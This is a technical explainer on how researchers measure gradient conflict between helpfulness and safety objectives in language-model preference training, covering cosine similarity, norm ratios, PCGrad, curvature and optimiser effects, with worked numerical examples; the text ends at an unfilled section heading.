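# Measuring gradient conflict between safety, helpfulness and other preference objectives

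## What does it mean for two training objectives to conflict?

Developers train a language model towards several qualities, or *objectives*, at once. A chat assistant should be helpful, carrying out the user's requests well, and safe, avoiding harmful output. Most developers also want it to be honest. One set of internal numbers produces all of the model's behaviour, so a change that makes the model more helpful can make it less safe, and vice versa. To look for this during training, researchers work out how each objective alone would change those numbers, then compare the changes. If the changes for two objectives point in opposing directions, the objectives are in *gradient conflict*.

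People also speak of conflict when annotators prefer one answer for helpfulness and another for safety, or when no trained model is best on every objective. Gradient conflict is different from both, and measuring one of the three does not measure the others.

### Losses, gradients and shared parameters

A model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small language model has half a billion of them. Call the whole list $\theta$. A *loss* $L(\theta)$ is a single number for how badly the model does on some set of examples; lower is better. The *gradient* $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list as long as $\theta$, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter rises. A training step therefore goes against the gradient,

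$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size.

Now let two losses depend on the same parameters, $L_h$ for helpfulness and $L_s$ for safety, with gradients $g_h$ and $g_s$. A small step that uses only the helpfulness gradient changes the safety loss by roughly

$$L_s(\theta - \eta g_h) - L_s(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_h^\top g_s .$$

The inner product $g_h^\top g_s$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The helpfulness step also lowers the safety loss if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu et al., 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths.

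Comparing the gradients of two objectives requires shared parameters. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) separates the parameters that every task uses from those that belong to one task. Only the shared parameters receive a gradient from more than one loss, so two entirely separate networks cannot be in gradient conflict, even if their goals conflict.

### Where each objective gets its own gradient

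Training on preferences usually starts from *preference pairs*. A pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label that marks one response, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$, on a stated objective. A *reward model* learns from such pairs to give any response a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The standard recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that $y^+$ wins is $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability:

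$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\right].$$

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models with this loss on helpfulness pairs, on harmlessness pairs, and on a mixture. Ordinary training on a mixture yields one averaged gradient per step. Getting a gradient for each objective requires computing the loss separately on the helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness pairs, then differentiating each loss.

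For a pair of responses, let the margin $m$ be the first response's score minus the second's. The gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-m)\nabla m$ if the label favours the first response and $\sigma(m)\nabla m$ if it favours the second. So when the helpfulness and safety labels disagree on a pair and one score has to serve both, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the network's architecture. Some pipelines avoid this by design. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), for example, fits a reward model for helpfulness and an independent cost model for harm, so gradient conflict can arise only later, when one language model learns from both.

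Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Suppose we want a language model $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best such model has a closed form:

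$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss on the language model itself:

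$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right].$$

With several objectives, there is one such loss for each. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the same formula once per objective, with that objective's own winner and loser, and takes the gradient of each. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) also computes a separate gradient on each objective's own preference data at every training step, before combining the gradients into one update.

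In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, reward models score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, describe the usual way of handling several rewards, which is to maximise a weighted sum of them minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. This combines the rewards before any gradient is computed, so there are no separate gradients to compare. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, keep the rewards separate. They sample a group of responses to each prompt and compute an *advantage* for each response under each reward. In their helpfulness and safety experiments, this is how far the response scores above or below the group's average. Each reward then has its own training objective, built from its advantages and clipped to limit how far one batch can move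 the model, and its own gradient over all trainable parameters. They maximise these objectives, whereas a loss is minimised, but reversing both gradients leaves their inner product unchanged.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues minimise a single loss, $-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)$, where $J_R$ is the expected helpfulness reward, $J_C$ is the expected harm cost, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is a weight that grows while the model is too harmful. The gradient of each term can still be computed separately, and $\lambda$ changes the length of the safety gradient but not its direction.

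### Datasets with separate labels

Three public datasets recur in this work, and they differ in whether two objectives ever meet on the same pair of responses.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced HH-RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to a model, either asking for help and picking the more helpful reply, or trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picking the more harmful reply. The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and a second round added 52,000 and 2,000 respectively. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons come from different conversations, so no pair of replies has both labels, and the topics and tone of the prompts differ along with the objective.

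*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Humans and an AI system annotated the data jointly. Part of the comparison data ranks each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a researcher can hold the text fixed and vary only the objective. In the data for the cost model, the "winner" of a pair is the more *harmful* response. Anyone who builds a safety loss from it has to swap winner and loser first, or every measured sign will be reversed.

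To build *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset has no safety labels. To make preference pairs, Vári-Kakas and colleagues take all six pairings of the four answers and keep a pair for an objective only if the two answers' scores on that objective differ. The objectives share prompts and responses but not always pairs, since a pair tied on honesty is dropped for that objective but may well be kept for helpfulness.

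### Three levels of conflict

Suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous gas from household cleaners. One response gives a working recipe, and the other refuses and warns of the danger.

*Label disagreement* concerns only these two responses, and it exists before any training starts. An annotator who judges helpfulness picks the recipe, and an annotator who judges safety picks the refusal. Dai and colleagues give a real example of this, in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. The fuller answer is labeled more helpful, and the refusal is labeled more harmless.

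Helpfulness and safety have a *gradient conflict* at a given point in training when a small gradient step that lowers the helpfulness loss raises the safety loss. Whether they conflict depends on the model's current parameters and the batches of examples used to compute the losses. In the example, the step that makes the recipe more likely also makes the refusal less likely.

*Conflict between final models* exists when training cannot produce a single model that is both as helpful as the most helpful model and as safe as the safest one. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each objective alone and for both together. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness-only model scored 9.52 for helpfulness and −11.77 for harmlessness, and the safety-only model scored −7.21 and 13.05. The joint model with the best average scored 7.48 and 7.92, lower on each objective than the model trained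 for that objective alone. On HH-RLHF, however, their best joint model scored 12.87 for helpfulness, while the helpfulness-only model scored 9.44. Training on one objective alone therefore doesn't reliably produce the best achievable score on that objective, so a joint model's lower score is weaker evidence of conflict than it seems.

Disagreeing labels need not produce conflicting gradients, because a batch holds many pairs. In most datasets, a good share of pairs set a clear answer against a muddled one, and both labels favour the clear one. If those pairs contribute more to the gradients than the gas recipe does, the batch gradients agree. Gradients can also conflict without any disagreement between labels. In HH-RLHF, labels cannot disagree on a pair, but one batch may contain a request about bleaching a shirt, where the better reply answers, and the other may contain the gas request,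 where the better reply refuses. If the model does not yet tell the two requests apart, the first batch can push it to be more willing to talk about bleach and the second to be less willing.

That sort of conflict can disappear as the model learns the difference, which is one reason opposed gradients do not imply that the final models must conflict. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward models trained mainly on one of their two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on the mixture learned both, and larger models performed better and were less sensitive to the proportions. Tanwar and Atanasova found that mixed reward models often performed worse than single-objective ones, but they used GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are far smaller than the 52-billion-parameter models in the earlier work. Model size could explain the different results, though the evaluations also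 differ.

A toy problem from Vári-Kakas and colleagues makes the point without any language at all. It has two parameters and two losses:

$$L_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2-1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 20\left[\exp\!\big((\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2-1)^2\big)-1\right].$$

Both losses are zero at $(0,1)$, so that solution is optimal for both and no trade-off is needed. Training starts at $(0.8, -0.2)$, where the gradients are $(1.6, -2.4)$ and about $(-22.7, 5.7)$. Their inner product is about −50 and their cosine similarity is −0.74, which is strong conflict by the usual definition. Plain training on the average of the two losses still reaches the common solution after 1,201 steps.

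Agreement at one step is also weak evidence that the objectives will agree later. Early in training, a model may improve on both simply by writing clearer answers, and the trade-off over the gas recipe starts to matter only once those gains have run out.

### The Pareto front and Pareto-critical points

Defining conflict between final models precisely requires comparing them on several objectives without adding the scores together. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no available model dominates it, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all such models. Moving between two points on the front with different scores means losing on at least one objective. Researchers approximate the front by training many models with different weights on the objectives, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues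 note that fixed weights cannot reach the parts of a front that bend inwards.

Nobody can check a network against every other possible network, so the theory falls back on a local test. A point is *Pareto critical* (many papers write "Pareto stationary") if no direction of movement lowers all the losses at once, to first order. Chen and colleagues give the equivalent test in terms of gradients: there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that add up to one and make the weighted gradients cancel,

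$$\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla L_i(\theta) = 0 .$$

With two objectives and neither gradient zero, cancellation requires the gradients to point in exactly opposite directions, a cosine similarity of −1. At any other angle a small enough step along $-(g_h/\|g_h\| + g_s/\|g_s\|)$ lowers both losses. A cosine of −0.3 therefore counts as gradient conflict and still leaves room to improve helpfulness and safety together. (Three objectives can reach a critical point with milder angles, since three equally long gradients spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane also cancel.)

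Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto critical, but Sener and Koltun point out that the reverse may not hold. In the toy problem, the gradient of $L_2$ is zero everywhere on the circle $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2=1$, so every point on it passes the test for criticality when all the weight is on $L_2$, even though $(0,1)$ dominates the others. Standard multiple-gradient descent, which searches for a direction in which all losses fall, stalled near that circle when Vári-Kakas and colleagues ran it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even a Pareto-optimal solution may be unacceptable on a critical task. For example, a model that gives the gas recipe to everyone could be on the Pareto front simply because no model is more helpful.

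### Three candidate causes

When an assistant is trained on both objectives, a negative cosine similarity between their gradients may have several causes. It may reflect a real trade-off, as with requests like the gas recipe, where no available response is more helpful without being less safe. It may come from label noise, meaning labels that do not reflect the quality they should record. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and Ji and colleagues report inconsistent harm-category labels among their annotators. It may also come from sampling noise, because each batch is a small draw from the data and the gradients of two batches can oppose each other by chance. Larger batches reduce sampling noise and better annotation reduces label noise, but neither removes a real trade-off. Conflict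 that remains after both changes still does not prove a trade-off, because the toy problem has exact losses, no labels and a solution that is perfect for both objectives, yet its gradients start out opposed.

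## How are the direction and size of the gradients measured?

Researchers measure gradient conflict by computing the gradient of the helpfulness loss, $g_H$, and the gradient of the safety loss, $g_S$, at the same fixed setting of the shared parameters, then comparing the two. Most mistakes come from reading a negative cosine between them as proof that training is damaging one of the objectives.

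### Three numbers per step

At a single training step, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pause before the update and hold the parameters $\theta$ fixed. If the model moves between the two gradient computations, part of any difference between the gradients comes from the move.
2. Run the helpfulness batch through the model, compute the helpfulness loss, and work backwards through the network to get $g_H$. Copy it somewhere safe and clear the gradient buffer. Training libraries usually add a new gradient to whatever the buffer already holds, so skipping this gives $g_H + g_S$ where $g_S$ should be.
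3. Do the same with the safety batch to get $g_S$.
4. Compute the two squared lengths, $n_H^2 = g_H^\top g_H$ and $n_S^2 = g_S^\top g_S$, and the inner product $d = g_H^\top g_S$.
5. Let training take its ordinary step, then repeat the measurement at later steps.

Fang and colleagues compute these same three numbers at every update of their helpfulness and safety runs. Each number is a sum over parameters, so when a model is spread over several devices, each device can sum over its own share and the totals can be added. A researcher who stores the three numbers for each layer can likewise recover the values for the whole network later. This would not work with cosines stored for each layer, because they do not add or average to the cosine for the whole network.

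The result should be a distribution over steps, or preferably a curve, because the relation between two gradients changes during training. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It tracked the cosine between gradients from different languages in a one-billion-parameter model, and from different text domains in a 750-million-parameter one. The cosines started high and fell during training. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) plots the cosine between safety and task gradients at each step for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That cosine fluctuates around zero and is often negative. A single average over either run would miss most of this variation.

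Averaging can hide conflict within a step. In Fang and colleagues' helpfulness and safety runs, each training step contains four parameter updates. Over steps 67 to 100, their full method had a positive mean cosine of 0.265, although 19.1% of the updates had a negative cosine.

### Scores built from the three numbers

In these symbols, the *cosine similarity* is

$$c = \frac{g_H^\top g_S}{n_H\, n_S}.$$

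Cosine similarity, $c$, runs from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). It measures direction but not size. Multiplying the safety loss by ten makes $g_S$ ten times longer without turning it, so $c$ stays the same. Some papers rescale it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) computes $(1-c)/2$ separately for each attention head, a small component of the network that moves information between words. On this scale, 0.5 means a right angle and anything above 0.5 is gradient conflict, so 0.45 means slight agreement, not "45% conflict". The score deliberately leaves out size, which the paper measures with a separate sensitivity term.

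Cosines in large networks also tend to be small. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares gradients with the direction that would turn an aligned model back into its pretrained version, and reports full-parameter cosines of around 0.006 even where the correlation was significant. To get larger values, it computes the cosine over only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training changed most. For one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raises the value from 0.029 to 0.119. The larger value is easier to read, but it describes only those 1,000 parameters, so it can't replace $c$ in calculations about the whole update.

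The *conflict rate* is the share of steps at which $c < 0$, so a cosine of −0.001 counts the same as one of −0.9. With more than two objectives, the unit of counting also changes. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) count the share of conflicting *pairs* of gradients in each epoch (one pass through the data), and 40 tasks make 780 pairs. They also found that the rate depends on training settings. Judging by the variances they report, on Taskonomy, a set of image tasks, it varied about 27 times as much across learning rates as across model widths. Conflict rates from runs with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

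The *norm ratio*, $n_H/n_S$, compares the lengths of the helpfulness and safety gradients but not their directions. Its plain average is misleading. If the helpfulness gradient is ten times longer than the safety gradient at one step and ten times shorter at the next, the ratios are 10 and 0.1. Their mean is about 5, even though neither gradient is larger overall. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio avoids this problem.

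*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* defines a *magnitude similarity* instead:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,n_H\, n_S}{n_H^2 + n_S^2}.$$

Gradient magnitude similarity equals 1 when the two gradients have the same length and falls towards 0 as the ratio between their lengths grows. A ratio of 2 gives 0.8 and a ratio of 10 gives about 0.2. Because the formula treats both objectives alike, a low value does not show which gradient is longer, which is the main thing someone worried about safety needs to know.

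### When does the summed step raise one of the losses?

The usual way to train on both objectives is to add the losses, which adds the gradients. Each step then moves the parameters by $-\eta(g_H + g_S)$. To first order, any small move $\Delta\theta$ changes the safety loss by $g_S^\top \Delta\theta$, so the summed step changes it by

$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\, g_S^\top (g_H + g_S) = -\eta\,(n_S^2 + c\, n_H n_S) = -\eta\, n_S\,(n_S + c\, n_H).$$

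As long as the safety gradient isn't zero, the safety loss rises exactly when

$$n_S < -c\, n_H .$$

The right-hand side of $n_S < -c\, n_H$ is the length of the part of the helpfulness gradient that points directly opposite the safety gradient. If that part is longer than the whole safety gradient, the combined update makes the safety objective worse. Swapping $S$ and $H$ gives the condition for helpfulness to get worse, $n_H < -c\, n_S$.

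The two losses cannot both rise, because their total changes by $-\eta\|g_H+g_S\|^2$, which is never positive. When the gradients are equally long, neither loss can rise, however strongly they conflict. When the cosine $c$ is negative, the safety loss rises only if the helpfulness gradient is more than $1/|c|$ times as long as the safety gradient. That means more than twice as long at a cosine of −0.5 and more than twenty times as long at −0.05. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them halves the step but does not change this threshold. Weighting the losses does change it, because each gradient's length is then multiplied by its weight.

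A two-parameter example shows how much the lengths matter. Let $g_S = (-0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $g_H = (4, 0)$. The inner product is −2.4 and the cosine is −0.6. The summed gradient is $(3.4, 0.8)$, and its inner product with $g_S$ is −1.4, so the step raises the safety loss by $1.4\eta$. The condition gives the same answer, since $1 < 0.6 \times 4$. If the helpfulness gradient is shortened to $(1, 0)$, the cosine is still −0.6, but the sum is $(0.4, 0.8)$ and both losses fall by $0.4\eta$.

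| | $g_H = (4, 0)$ | $g_H = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Counts towards the conflict rate | yes | yes |
| Norm ratio $n_H/n_S$ | 4 | 1 |
| Magnitude similarity | 0.47 | 1 |
| $d/(n_H^2+n_S^2)$ | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| Change in helpfulness loss | $-13.6\eta$ | $-0.4\eta$ |
| Change in safety loss | $+1.4\eta$ | $-0.4\eta$ |

In the second case, a step along $g_S$ alone would have lowered the safety loss by $\eta$, so the helpfulness gradient still cancels 60% of the progress. This is a much milder problem than a rising loss, but the cosine is the same in both cases.

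The score in the fifth row of the table, from Li, Deng and colleagues, combines direction and size in one number. It equals $c\,\Phi/2$ and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example, it is closer to zero for the pair that harms safety. This is because the score measures how much of the two gradients cancels when they are added, and gradients cancel most when they are equal in size. The score is sensible to track if the total loss is what matters, but it can be misleading as a warning that one objective is losing out.

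Some researchers build the harm condition into the definition of conflict. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, call an objective's gradient conflicting when its inner product with the *average* gradient is negative. Li, Deng and colleagues use the total gradient instead. Under either definition, the pair with equal lengths doesn't conflict. Papers that define conflict differently could therefore report frequent conflict or none from the same training run.

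The condition depends on all three numbers from the same step, so separate averages cannot replace it. In a hypothetical run, half the steps have a cosine of −0.6 and a norm ratio of 4, and the other half have a cosine of 0.2 and a ratio of 1. The safety loss rises at half the steps. If the ratios are swapped between the halves, the average cosine is still −0.2 and the average ratio is still 2.5, but the safety loss never rises. Reporting the share of steps that meet $n_S < -c\, n_H$, alongside the conflict rate, distinguishes the two runs.

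### PCGrad and the negative-cosine definition

The habit of calling any negative cosine a conflict goes back largely to *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. Earlier work had used the cosine to decide whether an extra training task would help the main one, and whether two tasks were related. The 2020 paper needed a test for when to intervene. Its method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves two gradients alone if their cosine is zero or positive. If the cosine is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

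$$g_H' = g_H - \frac{g_H^\top g_S}{n_S^2}\, g_S, \qquad g_S' = g_S - \frac{g_H^\top g_S}{n_H^2}\, g_H .$$

Each projected gradient is at right angles to the other objective's original gradient. The optimiser then receives $g_H' + g_S'$. For the pair $(4,0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the projected gradients are $(2.56, 1.92)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, and their sum is $(2.56, 2.72)$. An update with this sum lowers the safety loss by $0.64\eta$, whereas the plain sum raises it by $1.4\eta$. The helpfulness loss falls by $10.24\eta$ instead of $13.6\eta$. With two objectives, neither loss rises to first order. With three or more, PCGrad handles the pairs one after another in random order, and Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) point out in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* that the final sum may still oppose one of the original gradients.

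The 2020 paper states that conflicting gradients (those with a negative cosine) are "not detrimental on their own" and attributes the harm to a combination of conflict, very unequal lengths and high curvature, meaning that the slope of the loss changes quickly along the step. The worked example shows why the explanation needs curvature. To first order, the plain sum lowers the total of the two losses by $12.2\eta$ and PCGrad lowers it by only $10.88\eta$. At the same $\eta$, the plain sum lowers the total more whenever $c < -\Phi$. With milder conflict the order reverses. For $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, PCGrad lowers the total by $1.28\eta$ and the plain sum by only $0.8\eta$. PCGrad's advantage there comes entirely from length, since its sum points the same way as the plain one and is 1.6 times as long. For small steps of equal length, the plain sum always lowers the total at least as much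 as PCGrad, because it follows the direction of steepest descent.

When $c \le -\Phi$, PCGrad can therefore do better on the total loss only through effects that the first-order estimate leaves out, and these matter most when steps are large. The paper proves that one projected step does at least as well as the plain one if three conditions hold together. The angle must be wide enough for the difference in lengths, $c \le -\Phi$. The curvature along the summed gradient must exceed $\xi L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change and

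$$\xi = (1-c^2)\,\frac{\|g_H-g_S\|^2}{\|g_H+g_S\|^2}.$$

The theorem also requires the step to be at least a certain size. When the gradients differ in length, its condition on the angle is stricter than the harm condition. At a norm ratio of 4, the safety loss starts to rise at a cosine of −0.25, but $c \le -\Phi$ requires a cosine of −0.47 or lower. The pair $(4,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$ meets the angle condition but fails the curvature condition, because $\xi$ is 1.14 and the curvature would have to be at least $1.14L$, when it cannot exceed $L$. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that projecting would help the total loss for this pair, even though the plain step hurts safety.

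As evidence that the three conditions occur together, the paper tracks the first 100 training iterations on two simulated robot tasks, reaching and pressing a button. The curvature stayed high, and $c \le -\Phi$ held at most of the conflicting iterations until the model began to solve the second task. This test is small, and the tasks are very different from language tasks. Royer and colleagues found a less worrying pattern when they trained image models to recognise 40 facial attributes. Conflicts became more frequent towards the end of training, but the loss kept falling and the conflicts did no visible harm to the final model.

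*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines conflict as a negative cosine and says that a step that improves one objective "will necessarily harm the other". This is true of a small step along one gradient alone, the case that *Recon* (2023) works through, but other steps can improve both objectives unless the gradients are exactly opposed. *Gradient Surgery* measured a cosine of 0.02 between the user-task and safety gradients when the user's data was clean, falling to −0.16 as the share of malicious examples grew. At −0.16, a small step along the unweighted sum of the two gradients would raise the safety loss only if the user-task gradient were more than six times as long as the safety gradient.

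### Large steps and curvature

Everything so far treats the loss as a flat slope. The next term in the expansion depends on curvature. With $u = g_H + g_S$ and $H_S$ the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss,

$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\, g_S^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, u^\top H_S\, u .$$

For the harmless pair, with $g_H = (1,0)$, suppose the safety loss has curvature $k$ along $u$, so that $u^\top H_S u = k\|u\|^2 = 0.8k$. The safety loss then changes by $-0.4\eta + 0.4k\eta^2$, which is positive when $\eta$ exceeds $1/k$. A step of 0.01 therefore lowers the safety loss at a curvature of 50 but raises it at a curvature of 200, even though the gradients, cosine and norm ratio are the same in both cases.

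Nobody computes the full curvature matrix for a large model, since it has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, but a simpler check takes little compute. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* estimates curvature by doubling the gap between the actual change in the total loss after an update and the change that the gradient predicts. The same comparison works for one objective. One can recompute the safety loss on the same batch after the step and compare its actual change with the predicted change. If the two differ greatly, the cosine at the starting point explains little about what the step did. Even a perfect match covers only that batch, and the loss on other safety examples may have changed differently.

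### The optimiser changes the direction

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which, unlike plain gradient descent, transform the gradient before applying it. Hattler and colleagues identify two ways this can bring back a conflict that is absent from the current gradients. One is momentum. With the usual setting, the update direction is 90% a running average from earlier steps and 10% the current gradient, so a direction that once suited both objectives can dominate after it stops suiting one of them. The other is adaptive scaling, in which Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients.

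Adam's scaling alone can reverse the sign of the inner product between an update and a gradient. With $g_H = (1,0)$ and $g_S = (-0.6,0.8)$, as before, the plain step lowers both losses. But if recent gradients have been about 0.1 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, Adam changes the summed gradient from $(0.4, 0.8)$ to $(4, 0.8)$. Its inner product with $g_S$ is then −1.76, so the safety loss rises by $1.76\eta$. *MAdam* (2026) gives the general form, in which the relevant sign is that of $g_S^\top M^{-1} u$, where $M$ is the diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors. This can differ from the sign of $g_S^\top u$, and the paper demonstrates the reversal on a synthetic problem with two tasks.

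It is unclear how often the optimiser introduces conflict in safety training. Hattler and colleagues tested a way to remove such conflict in networks that solve physics equations. They used ConFIG, a method that finds a direction opposing none of the objectives, and passed its output through Adam. They then zeroed every entry of Adam's update whose sign disagreed with ConFIG's direction and rescaled the remaining entries. On three equations, this reduced the error by 19% to 28% compared with ConFIG and ordinary Adam. Removing the conflict introduced by Adam probably contributed to the improvement, but the masking also makes the update follow the current gradient more closely, which could help for other reasons.

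Fang and colleagues reconcile their two gradients, clip the length of the result, and pass it to AdamW. Clipping shortens the combined gradient without changing its direction, so it cannot reverse the sign of that gradient's inner product with the safety gradient $g_S$, but AdamW can. A researcher who wants to know what an update did to safety therefore also needs to record the inner product of $g_S$ with the actual change in the parameters.

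### Cost in memory and backward passes

Ordinary training needs one backward pass per step, on the total loss, while measuring the gradients of $K$ objectives takes $K$ backward passes. When each objective has its own preference pairs, this adds less computation than the number of passes suggests, because each example still goes through the network once. When several rewards score the same responses, each reward needs its own backward pass over the same text.

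Memory is usually the harder limit. Taking the inner product of two gradients requires keeping the first in memory while computing the second. Fang and colleagues train all of the roughly 4 billion parameters in a Qwen3 model, so one extra gradient at two bytes per number takes about 8 gigabytes. For the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, it would take over a terabyte, and Li, Deng and colleagues consider methods that store a gradient for every task impractical at that scale. Royer and colleagues also found memory to be the main bottleneck. They warn against using smaller batches to save memory, because batch size itself changes the conflict rate.

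Researchers have tried to reduce the computation in methods that use the gradients at every step. Liu and colleagues compute the average gradient and the separate gradients of only a few objectives, then treat the rest as one group, whose gradient they obtain by subtraction. This saves a lot of computation with 40 tasks but none with only helpfulness and safety, because the average and one separate gradient already take two backward passes. *GCond* (2025) builds up each update from many small batches, with 6,144 examples in all, and samples the task gradients sparsely. Training ran about twice as fast as when it computed every task's gradient in turn, and the learning curves did not differ significantly.

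Someone who only wants to measure conflict can do so less often, because the update doesn't depend on the measurement. Training can run normally and stop for the extra computation at, say, every fiftieth step. Even if a measured step takes twice as long as an ordinary one, this adds only about 2% to the training time. Those steps still need the extra memory, but the stored gradient can sit in ordinary system memory, which is slower but far more plentiful than accelerator memory.

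## Which choices of data, parameters and loss change the measured value?

Helpfulness and safety gradients depend on the examples, parameters and loss used to compute them. Changing any of these can turn a positive cosine between the two gradients into a negative one, even if the model and the two objectives stay the same.

### One pair, two labels

The simplest case is a pair of responses that has both a helpfulness label and a safety label, with one score that has to satisfy both. Let $z_H$ be 1 if the helpfulness label favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second, and define $z_S$ in the same way for safety. With $m$ as the margin, each objective's gradient is $-z\,\sigma(-zm)\,\nabla m$. The sigmoid is always positive, so the cosine is $z_H z_S$, which is +1 when the labels agree and −1 when they disagree. If the labels disagree on a share $q$ of the pairs, the mean of the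 per-pair cosines is

$$(1-q)(+1) + q(-1) = 1 - 2q .$$

A disagreement rate of 20% therefore gives a mean of 0.6 in any network at any stage of training, as long as $\nabla m$ is not zero. The mean depends only on the labels, so counting disagreements gives the same value without a backward pass.

The identity also holds for DPO. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the DPO gradient on one pair as a number times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Swapping the labels reverses that difference, so the cosine is −1. The SimPO loss divides each log-probability by the response's length, which changes the margin, but the cosine is still −1 because both labels act on the same margin. IPO is an exception because its loss aims for a fixed target margin. Once the margin is larger than the target,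 training on either label reduces it, so the cosine is +1 even though the labels disagree.

Most papers report the cosine between batch gradients, which need not equal $1-2q$. The two match if all margins are zero and the vectors $\nabla m$ for different pairs are equally long and orthogonal to each other. They can differ even in sign if these vectors share a direction. Suppose a model can so far learn only to prefer longer or shorter responses, so that $\nabla m$ is the same for every pair when the longer response comes first. The helpfulness labels favour the longer response in 70% of pairs, and the safety labels favour it in 40%, all of which are among that 70%. The labels disagree on 30% of pairs, so $q = 0.3$ and the mean per-pair cosine is 0.4. But the helpfulness batch pushes the model towards longer responses and the safety batch pushes it towards shorter ones, so the batch cosine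 is −1.

The batch cosine also changes as the model learns. When the labels agree on a pair, its weight $\sigma(-zm)$ shrinks as the model gets the pair right. When they disagree, the two weights are $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$, which add up to one. Take a batch with 10% disagreement and pair gradients at right angles. When all margins are zero at the start, the cosine is 0.8. Once the agreed pairs have a margin of 3 in the right direction and the disputed pairs are still at zero, the cosine is −0.85, even though the labels haven't changed. A cosine that falls during training may therefore mean only that the model has learned most of what the two sets of labels agree on.

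### Separate output heads

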